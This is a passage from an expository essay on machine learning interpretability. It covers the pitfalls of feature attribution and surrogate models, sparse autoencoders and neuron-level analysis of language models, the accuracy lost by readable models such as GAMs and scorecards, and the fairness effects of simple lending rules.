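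Calculating exact scores for 20 inputs would require about a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the scores. To leave an input out, they often replace its value with values from other people's records, as if the inputs were independent. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn that this creates unrealistic cases. For example, the bank's program might combine one applicant's empty credit history with another's four late payments. The forest's output for this impossible person would then affect a real applicant's score.

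### Agreement for the wrong reason

A surrogate tree describes the whole model instead of one prediction. The bank runs the forest on its records, replaces the borrowers' actual outcomes with the forest's decisions, and grows a small decision tree to predict those decisions. The usual measure of faithfulness is the share of cases in which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{tree}(x_i)=\text{forest}(x_i)\bigr]$$

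The bracket equals 1 when the decisions match and 0 when they don't.

This measure can be high when the explanation is wrong. Suppose the forest rejects everyone from the north of the city and accepts everyone else. The bank wants an explanation in financial terms, so it gives the tree only financial inputs. Northern residents tend to have more debt, and the tree's only rule ends up being to reject applicants whose debt is above 40% of their income.

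| | Debt above 40% | Debt of 40% or less |
|---|---|---|
| North (forest rejects) | 190 applicants | 10 applicants |
| Elsewhere (forest accepts) | 20 applicants | 780 applicants |

The tree agrees with the forest on 970 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 97%. But the forest doesn't use debt in any of its decisions. If the 190 northern applicants with high debt paid off everything they owed, the forest would still reject all of them. The reverse may have happened with COMPAS, where a surrogate relied on race although the original model might not have.

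More records of the same kind would not expose the error, because debt and district would be correlated in those too. The bank would have to lower the debt figure in the 190 records, keep the address the same, and run both models again. The tree would then accept all 190, and the forest would accept none.

A surrogate can also outperform the model it explains. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) fits if-then rules to a neural network's outputs on medical records. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates sets of rules, keeping those that match more of the network's outputs and, in one version, those with fewer conditions. The rules sometimes outperformed the network, especially on patients with extreme values. A hospital could therefore benefit from replacing the network with the rules. If it keeps the network, however, the rules are an unfaithful explanation for every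 patient whom they classify correctly and the network does not.

### Whether a partial explanation is enough

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would be equivalent to the black box, so people could use the explanation instead. If they still need the original, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. For decisions about bail or medical treatment, Rudin thinks people should use an interpretable model from the start.

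The first step of this argument is hard to dispute for explanations of a whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But people seldom need the whole model explained, and a statement about one applicant's late payments can be exactly true even if it could not replace the forest.

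Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend stating the purpose before choosing a method. In their example, a model was trained on 20 inputs that were pure noise. Breiman's method of scrambling one input at a time, applied to new data, showed that none of the inputs mattered, while SHAP showed that the model relied on many of them. Both results were correct, because the model used inputs that were useless for prediction. Someone deciding which data to collect would want Breiman's method, while someone checking the model for improper influences would want SHAP.

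This is a good reply to the claim that partial explanations are worthless, but a poor reason to use a complex model. Molnar and colleagues consider it a mistake to explain an opaque model when a readable one would have predicted about as well. The reply also holds only if the method suits the question it is used to answer, and SHAP may not suit one very common question.

### Scores that do not show which way to move

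A rejected applicant usually wants to know what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that SHAP scores may be no better than guessing for this purpose. The theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline to the input, also has both properties.

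Suppose a model predicts risk from years of employment alone, and gives an applicant a risk of 30%, against an average of 20%. Completeness requires the scores to add up to that difference, so years of employment gets a score of +10 points. But the risk curve could be rising or falling at that applicant's position, so the score doesn't show whether another year in the job would lower the applicant's predicted risk.

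With many inputs, the proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant unchanged and alters it far away until the score takes any value one likes. A rising and a falling model can therefore have the same score. For any rule that uses the score to decide between two such behaviours,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the rule's worst-case rates of correctly recognising each behaviour. If a rule recognises falling curves at least 80% of the time, it can guarantee recognising rising ones at most 20% of the time. Somebody who ignored the model and answered "falling" 80% of the time would do equally well.

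The theorem applies to neural networks but not to linear models, because it requires a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way. It is also a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce the models used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the average case. For curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they state that the score at $x=1$ has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time if the average of $x^n$ over the baseline is between a half and one.

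That needs a further condition. The baseline can matter more than the method. With $n=2$ and a baseline whose values average zero but whose squares average 0.75, the sign is wrong for 31% of curves. With the single value 0.87 as the baseline, whose square is almost the same, the sign is wrong for only about 1%, because comparing the model at 0.87 and at 1 nearly gives its slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. LIME and simple gradients could do better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

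They recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. The bank can delete the late payments from the application and report that the risk drops from 50% to 10%. Scoring inputs in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, but it reaches a positive result for group scores. In the loan example, it is exact to say that late payments and high debt together add 40 points, but how those points are divided between the two is a matter of convention.

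### Simplified models on new kinds of input

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network often simplify it first, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its internal numbers vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such a simplified model still behaves like the original on inputs unlike those used to make it.

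Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of brackets of 20 kinds, nested up to ten deep. Each model had to predict which kind of bracket should close next. It learned to do this using attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the keys) to determine which positions to draw information from. The first layer computed how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second found the most recent one still open.

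Friedman and colleagues then reduced the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions. On new strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. A researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do. The simplification seems to have preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough for the familiar arrangements, but lost finer distinctions that the unfamiliar ones required.

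Another simplification restricted the model to only the highest-scoring earlier position. The simplified version matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements but did slightly better on strings nested more than ten deep, so it would have led a researcher to overestimate the original model.

The same thing happened with models trained to complete Java code, whose simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a name used earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component that seems to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar input does not always reduce agreement. The models were small and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the results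 do not show how large the gaps would be in a commercial system. They are still a good reason to test an explanation on the inputs that matter most, such as attempts to misuse a model, as well as on a random sample of ordinary text.

### Rewriting the inside of a language model

A decision tree with a few branches can't stand in for a language model, so researchers have tried to replace the model's internal parts, many of which are neurons, with more readable ones. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and converts that sum into another number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total for each token that passes from layer to layer.

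Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit to label by the text that activates them, because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of a neuron. Two neurons could represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, with the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the direction identifies it. But the first neuron has a nonzero activation for all three concepts and the second for two, so neither has a clear label.

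A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the arrows. It is a small network trained on the activations $x$ of the large one:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d z+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ so that the reconstruction $\hat x$ is close to $x$ while nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero. The vector $z$ may have millions of entries, called features, with only a few dozen or a few hundred active for any token. Researchers then label the features by the text that activates them. Anthropic first tried this on a one-layer model, then scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time.

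The reconstruction is never perfect. Researchers can measure what it loses by running the language model with $\hat x$ in place of $x$ and seeing how much worse its predictions become. OpenAI did this in 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million features for GPT-4. With the reconstruction inserted at one point in the network, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computation, though the features may still have captured much of what GPT-4 did.

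A related tool, the transcoder, learns to produce a layer's output from its input using sparse features, so it can replace the layer's computation as well as describe its state. Putting transcoders throughout a network gives a replacement model, in which researchers can trace a behaviour from feature to feature. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes doing this for every layer of GPT-2, with separate transcoders for the attention components. The query and key transcoders have about 10 to 20 active features per token.

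In their 2025 circuit tracing work, Anthropic's researchers built replacement models from transcoders whose features could write to all later layers. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test network chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To explain a particular answer, the researchers therefore copied the original's attention patterns and added back the transcoders' errors, which made the outputs match exactly. When a prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could trace a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer "Austin". But the added errors have no labels, so any path through them is unexplained. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

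A model can lose much of its internal structure with only a small change in output. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might leave its most common predictions roughly right, while the same damage to GPT-2 could be obvious. This conjecture is a reason to prefer the comparison with training compute over the share of matching tokens, because the comparison is more sensitive to small differences between strong models.

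### How readable the neurons already were

In 2026, several groups returned to analyzing neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits on a model's neurons without training a substitute, and found that the neurons give as sparse a description of the model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

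Cammarata attributes much of the change to better tools and network designs. The last layer of InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, had almost no readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture that kept the same size and training data, at least 99% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Other neurons looked incoherent only because nobody had watched them develop. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

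The 90% figure is rough. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the number depends on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job. The comparison with 2023 also involves different models. Still, the InceptionV1 result is strong evidence that some opacity came from particular design choices rather than a need to pack concepts together.

Anthropic's results point the same way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. An automated description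 of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

Superposition could still be present despite these findings. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that it occurs in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, and not in the neurons. Shone and Dunlap also didn't find a separate neuron for each fact. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

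If neurons are readable, researchers can keep the important ones and test how well the model runs without the rest. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of training compute, as OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020, that increase is like cutting training compute by a little under half. Later estimates assume a floor below which loss can't fall, which would make the equivalent cut considerably larger. Even so, the increase in loss is small given how many activations were removed.

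The remaining 7.8% are still the original neurons, however, and still need to be explained. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' activations. When they switched a neuron off, substituting the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, at least where the neuron was strongly active. This is the most direct of these tests of whether the descriptions are faithful. But it replaces one neuron at a time, and small errors could add up if descriptions replaced all the neurons together.

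The number of neurons is the larger obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At ten words per description and 238 words a minute, a person would need about 200 hours to read the descriptions for a single token in the largest model. inneratom-ai also found that Qwen3.6 keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the Goodfire rule, not 7.8%, when the count includes a group of neurons that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

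The parts of a language model are probably much more readable than researchers believed in 2023, but there are far too many for a person to follow the whole computation. One way to reduce the number is to train networks with most of their connections set to zero. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that it is unclear how far the findings extend to the leading closed models, whose designs are secret.

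Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to decompose models fully into readable components, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team now prioritises detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions. Neurons may already be good enough for some of this work. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that steering a model's behaviour through neurons works about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

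## Models simple enough to read, and the accuracy they lose

A language model has too many neurons for anyone to read, even if each one is clear. People who predict loan defaults or hospital deaths from a table of records can instead restrict the model before training it, so that the result fits on a page. Such a model needs no separate explanation that might misrepresent it. Any loss is in the accuracy of its predictions, which people can measure.

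Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the restriction as an extra term in what training minimises:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)\;+\;C\cdot\text{Penalty}(f)$$

Here $f$ is a model from a permitted class $\mathcal F$, such as decision trees, and $z_i$ is one of the $n$ training records. The penalty counts whatever makes the model harder to read, and $C$ is the weight given to each unit. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong predictions, the penalty is the number of leaves on a tree, and $C$ is 0.01. An extra leaf is then worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the records.

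### Trees, scorecards and additive models

A sparse decision tree has only a few leaves, the end points where it makes predictions. A tree with eight leaves can make at most eight different predictions. Trees handle conditions that depend on each other well, such as treating high blood pressure as a warning sign only in men over 70, but they are bad at adding up many small effects. To count how many of ten risk factors a patient has, a tree must test for all ten on every path, which takes 1,024 leaves.

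The standard way to build a decision tree, CART, dates from 1984. It picks the question that best separates the records, then the best question for each resulting group, and never revises an earlier choice. Newer methods search for the best tree as a whole. On a small benchmark called Monk 2, Rudin and colleagues report that a CART tree with 16 leaves was right on 69.4% of test cases, while an optimised tree with 9 leaves was right on 73.2%. Breiman's B grade for the accuracy of trees therefore partly reflected how CART builds them.

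A scorecard adds up a few whole numbers. One for sleep apnea gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and 2 more for a BMI of at least 40, and subtracts 6 for women. Anyone with more than 1 point may need a diagnostic test. A 62-year-old man with a BMI of 32 scores 6, while a woman with the same age and BMI scores 0. High blood pressure adds 4 points for everyone who has it, because a scorecard can't make the value of one item depend on another. It also gives a 60-year-old the same 4 points for age as a 90-year-old, and gives a 59-year-old none.

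Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression can make a bad scorecard. If two weights are 5.3 and 6.1 and many others are below 0.4, rounding gives 5, 6 and zeros, although the small weights may matter a great deal together. Software that searches directly for whole-number weights produces better scorecards. In 2021 the search could take an hour for a few thousand records and a few dozen variables.

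A generalized additive model (GAM) has curves in place of points:

$$g(\mathbb E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_m(x_m)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that turns one input into a contribution, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The function $g$ converts the expected outcome $\mathbb E[y]$ to the scale on which the contributions add up, usually the logarithm of the odds if the outcome is yes or no. The three-parameter loan model is a GAM whose curves are the straight lines $4d$ and $0.5m$. If the curves could take other shapes, the risk could jump after the first late payment and then level off. A popular method, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds each curve by adding up many small trees that use only that curve's input.

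In a GAM, no input can change the effect of another. A GAM could not reproduce the forest that predicted a 50% risk for applicants with both late payments and high debt, and 10% for everyone else. A GAM with pairwise terms, or GA²M, can do so because it adds surfaces that depend on two inputs:

$$g(\mathbb E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

A GA²M still can't capture patterns that depend on three inputs at once. One example is whether three independent coin tosses give an odd number of heads. Knowing any two of the tosses doesn't help predict the answer, so a GA²M does no better than guessing, while a decision tree with eight leaves is always right.

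### Bicycle rentals and diabetes

How much accuracy these exclusions lose depends on the data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested models of increasing flexibility on six datasets, three of which appear below. The boosted trees are XGBoost, an opaque model that adds up the predictions of many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | Bicycle rentals (error) | California house prices (error) | Diabetes (AUC) |
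|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.825 |
| GAM (EBM) | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.829 |
| GAM with pairs (EBM) | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.831 |
| Boosted trees | 40.6 | 0.469 | 0.823 |

The errors are root mean squares, which give large misses extra weight. Lower errors and higher AUCs are better. On the bicycle data, the plain GAM's error is about two and a half times that of the boosted trees. Adding terms for pairs of features closes most of the gap, but the error is still about a fifth higher than the boosted trees'. The GAM with pairs does as well as the boosted trees on house prices, and even logistic regression matches them on diabetes.

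Koike attributes the bicycle result to strong interactions between the inputs. The hour and the type of day are an obvious candidate, because commuters ride at eight in the morning and people with the day off ride later. Suppose a city rents 400 bicycles at 8 a.m. on working days and 100 on days off, while at 2 p.m. it rents 200 on working days and 300 on days off. The best additive model predicts 300 for working days and 200 for days off at both hours, so it is wrong by 100 every time. A single term that combines hour and type of day would remove the error.

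The results for a single CART tree with default settings support this explanation. The tree can represent interactions of any order, and its error on the bicycle data was 58.6, far lower than the plain GAM's. On the diabetes data it had the worst AUC of any model, 0.656. That data has 21 health indicators for each of 70,692 people. Two people with the same indicators can easily differ in whether they have the disease, and a tree whose growth isn't limited will fit these chance differences.

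The GAM with pairs is less readable than its formula suggests. By default the EBM software includes up to five pairs per input, so the 13 bicycle inputs can produce as many as 65 surfaces on top of 13 curves. Koike also complains that the fitted shapes are too jagged to compare with what experts know. Koike's own model is a sum of 15 smooth hills or valleys, each over two inputs that training selects. Its error on bicycles was 66.0, and its AUC on diabetes was 0.824. So on the bicycle data there is a trade-off between accuracy and the number of plots a reader has to check, even among models that people call interpretable.

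### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin argues that most tables with noisy outcomes are like the diabetes data, and that very sparse models do about as well on them as black boxes. The argument starts from something Breiman noticed and named after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For many datasets, a large number of quite different models have almost the same error. The Rashomon set collects them:

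$$R(\mathcal F,\epsilon)=\{\,f\in\mathcal F : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\,\}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $f^*$ is the best model in the class, and $\epsilon$ is a difference too small to matter. If the best model misjudges 23% of loans and the bank doesn't care about differences of up to 3 percentage points, every model that misjudges 26% or fewer is in the set.

A large Rashomon set (the models that predict almost as well as the best one) is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose the best model is a wavy curve, and all curves within a certain distance of it predict almost as well. If every complicated curve has a simple one within that distance, such as a step function with a few steps, then the set must contain at least one simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls a large Rashomon set a certificate that simpler and accurate models exist, under suitable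 assumptions. The main assumption is that simple models can approximate complicated ones closely enough, which may be false for a particular dataset.

The size of the set is hard to measure directly. Rudin and colleagues suggest training several very different kinds of model. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and searching it for a readable model is worth the computing time.

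Noise makes the set larger. Suppose a complex model would misjudge 5% of loans and a simple one 10% if every outcome followed from the applicant's circumstances. Now let chance, such as an unexpected illness or a new job, reverse each outcome with probability $\rho$. A model's error $e$ becomes

$$e' = e(1-\rho)+(1-e)\rho = e+\rho(1-2e)$$

With $\rho$ = 0.2, the errors rise to 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so the simple model now falls within the bank's margin. The gap is also harder to detect, because in a test on 1,000 loans the standard error of the complex model's error rate nearly doubles, from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

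Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that random reversals like these raise the variance of the loss. They use a statistical bound to argue that this makes performance on new cases worse than on the training data. An analyst who sees this gap on held-out data switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees, where a larger share of all the models is nearly as good as the best. They show this larger share on 19 datasets and prove it for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also cite reports that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

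The last step is weaker than it may seem, because "the best" means the best in the simpler class. Many shallow trees may be nearly as good as the best shallow tree and still be worse than a forest. The theory gives a good reason to expect a simple model to do well on noisy data, but the analyst can confirm this for a given problem only by comparing the models on held-out data.

Rudin can point to such tests. Starting in 2007, Rudin's team used records dating back to the 1880s to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, and no complex method improved on logistic regression. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had described a similar experience in a comment on Breiman's 2001 essay. Hoadley's models performed the same with anywhere from 27 to 36 inputs, and a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this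 was an exception. Rudin and colleagues add that COMPAS, which may use over 130 inputs, seems no more accurate than a decision tree that uses only a couple.

They also argue that readability can raise accuracy, because people who can read a model find mistakes in the data. In New York, the power engineers' comments on the regression helped the team correct its dataset. A readable model also revealed the problematic asthma rule in the pneumonia data. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because their data never change. The benefit is real, but it doesn't require a team to deploy the readable model. The team could use that model to find the faults, correct them, and then deploy a more accurate opaque one.

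### Problems with little noise

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems and grants that the Rashomon effect may be weaker elsewhere. In image recognition, the right answer for a given picture hardly varies. Very large neural networks dominate there and in language. In the loan example, setting $\rho$ to zero restores the full gap of 5 points. If the task also depends on many interactions, a class of simple models may contain none close to the best model.

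The bicycle data seem to be partly of this kind. Boosted trees cut the regression's error by more than two thirds, which they could not have done if noise had dominated. The result also depends on which models count as simple. Rudin believes that Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models of the time were linear regressions and CART trees, and thinks GAMs and optimised trees would have removed it. A plain GAM improves on regression here, but its error is still 100, when 41 is possible.

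Rudin and colleagues agree that making a model sparser nearly always reduces its accuracy somewhat, especially when it becomes tiny. But they deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which they define differently for each field. For images, they accept neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, and they report that these networks lose no accuracy. A reader can see which comparisons such a network made but can't follow the whole calculation, as they could with a scorecard. This flexible definition makes it easier to defend the claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy. For models that a person can work through by hand, the evidence supports that claim mainly on noisy tabular data.

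### What the benchmarks find

In larger comparisons, too, the loss of accuracy on tabular data is often small. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned every model and made 68,500 runs in total. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This leaves open a trade-off on some datasets, and 20 is a small sample.

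*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers 216 datasets but compares only interpretable models with each other, so it can't show how much accuracy they lose to opaque ones. The choice of interpretable model mattered more for predicting numbers than for answering yes-or-no questions. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the EBM did best, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), and linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, the EBM led slightly and most of the others were hard to tell apart. A dataset's properties usually predicted which model would do best on the number tasks, but not on the yes-or-no ones.

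They use "interpretability tax" to describe the extra training time. Optimised sparse trees took about a hundred times as long to train as ordinary ones. The sparse trees were much smaller, but their accuracy was about the same or slightly lower, so the Monk 2 result looks like a favourable example. For a bank that trains a model once a year, even a long training run costs little compared with a wrong loan decision.

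Opaque models have improved since these comparisons began. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. A bank supplies its past loans together with a new applicant's details, and the network predicts the missing outcome directly, much as a language model continues a text. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one such network with 220 million parameters. It reports that every method in the top ten on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, was either a foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. None of the ten was a model that a person could read. Tabular foundation models are also harder to inspect than a forest, because they do not produce a separate set of rules for the bank's data.

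TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess in which the difference $\Delta$ between two ratings gives the stronger side's expected score:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of comparisons. The rating depends on how often a method wins, not on the size of its wins. *TabArena* (2025) gave a tuned neural network called RealMLP 1,569 points and TabICL, an early foundation model, 1,388. That gap implies that RealMLP would beat TabICL about 74% of the time. But on average, the best method for each dataset had an error only 6.4% lower than RealMLP's and 8.9% lower than TabICL's. A GAM could lose nearly every comparison and still be only slightly less accurate.

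In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. The new rankings, in which foundation models now win consistently on ordinary tables, are evidence against this claim, but they are compatible with a weaker version, that the wins are too small to matter for most decisions. Recent improvements have also been larger for predicting numbers than for yes-or-no questions. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) improved an existing foundation model and gained 127 points on the number-predicting half of another benchmark, BeyondArena, but only 43 on classification. BeyondArena also includes harder tests, such as predicting for a hospital not in the training data. According to Prior Labs, tuned conventional neural networks, which are also opaque, still did best on very large tables and when the test cases came from new groups or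 later dates.

### From an equation to a tally

Even a model that is readable in principle can be too long to use. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with one and simplified it step by step, measuring the loss each time. Their model is a single product of powers:

$$z(x)=\alpha\prod_{j=1}^{m}x_j^{\beta_j}$$

The same conversion as in the loan model turns $z$ into a probability. The exponent $\beta_j$ determines how strongly input $j$ affects the score and in which direction. For one set of 395,492 loans, the product has 42 inputs, including the interest received so far and the size of the last payment. Such a model could help a lender monitor existing loans, but not decide on new applications.

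They first pruned the equation by deleting the inputs with the smallest exponents. Next they replaced every remaining exponent with 1 or −1, which kept only the direction of each effect. Separately, they turned each input of the pruned equation into a yes-or-no condition, such as "last payment low", and gave it between one and five points. The simplest version, a tally, counts how many conditions hold.

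The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged cases that are real, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds.

| Version | Loan default | Credit default | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 0.380 | 0.677 |
| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 0.377 | 0.675 |
| Directions only | 0.642 | 0.381 | 0.621 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.303 | 0.018 |
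| Tally | 0.300 | 0.334 | 0.017 |
| Random guessing | 0.101 | 0.221 | 0.002 |

Pruning the loan model from 42 inputs to about seven barely reduced its accuracy. Discarding the size of each input's effect did not reduce accuracy on credit default, where many inputs contribute, but reduced it considerably on loans. Turning the inputs into conditions reduced accuracy the most, and it ruined the card fraud model.

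Much of that damage comes from where the cut-offs are set. Lumadjeng and colleagues always used the median, so about half of all cases meet any given condition. A fraudulent payment may stand out through a value that only one payment in a thousand has, but the scorecard gives it the same points as any other value above the median. The researchers fixed the cut-offs this way to isolate the effect of discarding the exact values. Their figures show that people should test a simplified model again after every step, because a rule can look just as sensible after it has stopped working. They don't show that scorecards in general are bad, since one with optimised cut-offs would probably lose less accuracy.

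People's preferences are a poor guide to how much accuracy a simplified model loses. The researchers showed 36 people four versions of a model for each of two datasets, without saying how accurate each was. On average, participants rated each of the three simplified rules as easier to understand than the pruned equation. Those who worked in finance or risk chose the directions-only rule in 57% of cases, while AI researchers chose the scorecard or the tally in 72%. On the loan data, the AI researchers' favourites were by far the least accurate.

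### When a simple rule is also less fair

Simplicity can also affect who gets the loans. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan study rules that rank applicants and accept those at the top. They assume that success depends on an applicant's characteristics and not on their group, but that members of a disadvantaged group have favourable characteristics less often. A simple rule ignores some characteristics, so it gives the same score to people who differ only in those. They prove that for every such rule, some more complex rule selects better applicants and accepts more people from the disadvantaged group.

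Suppose a bank's rule uses only late payments, and 200 applicants have none. The bank can lend to 100 of them. Applicants with savings repay 95% of the time and those without repay 85% of the time, whichever group they belong to.

| | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 80 | 20 |
| Disadvantaged group | 40 | 60 |

The simple rule can't distinguish between the 200 applicants, so the bank picks at random. On average, half of the loans go to each group, and 91% of borrowers repay. If the bank instead accepts the 40 disadvantaged applicants who have savings first, then picks the other 60 at random from everyone left, repayment rises to 92% and the disadvantaged group's share of the loans rises to 62.5%.

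Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simple rules create a reason to discriminate. For example, if a bank knows which applicants have savings, knowing their group tells it nothing more about whether they will repay. If the bank ignores savings, group membership helps predict repayment, because the advantaged group repays 93% of the time and the disadvantaged group 89%. A bank that cares only about repayment would then gain by favouring the advantaged group.

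The theorem proves that a better rule exists, but the bank may not be allowed to use it, because the better rule in this example takes group membership into account, which discrimination law often forbids. If the bank used savings and ignored group, it would lend only to people with savings. Repayment would rise to 95%, but the disadvantaged group's share of the loans would fall to a third. A more detailed model can therefore be more accurate but less equal. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a simple rule is fair because everyone can read it, but it doesn't show that replacing the rule with an opaque model will make lending fairer.

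### A measured loss in chess

Chess has none of the noise that helps simple models, since the result of any position under perfect play is fixed. It also has many interactions, because the value of a knight depends on where nearly every other piece stands. A chess program searches through possible moves and uses an evaluation function to estimate who is ahead in the positions it reaches. For years Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, used a hand-written evaluation function that added up terms a chess player would recognise, such as the value of each piece, king safety and pawn weaknesses.

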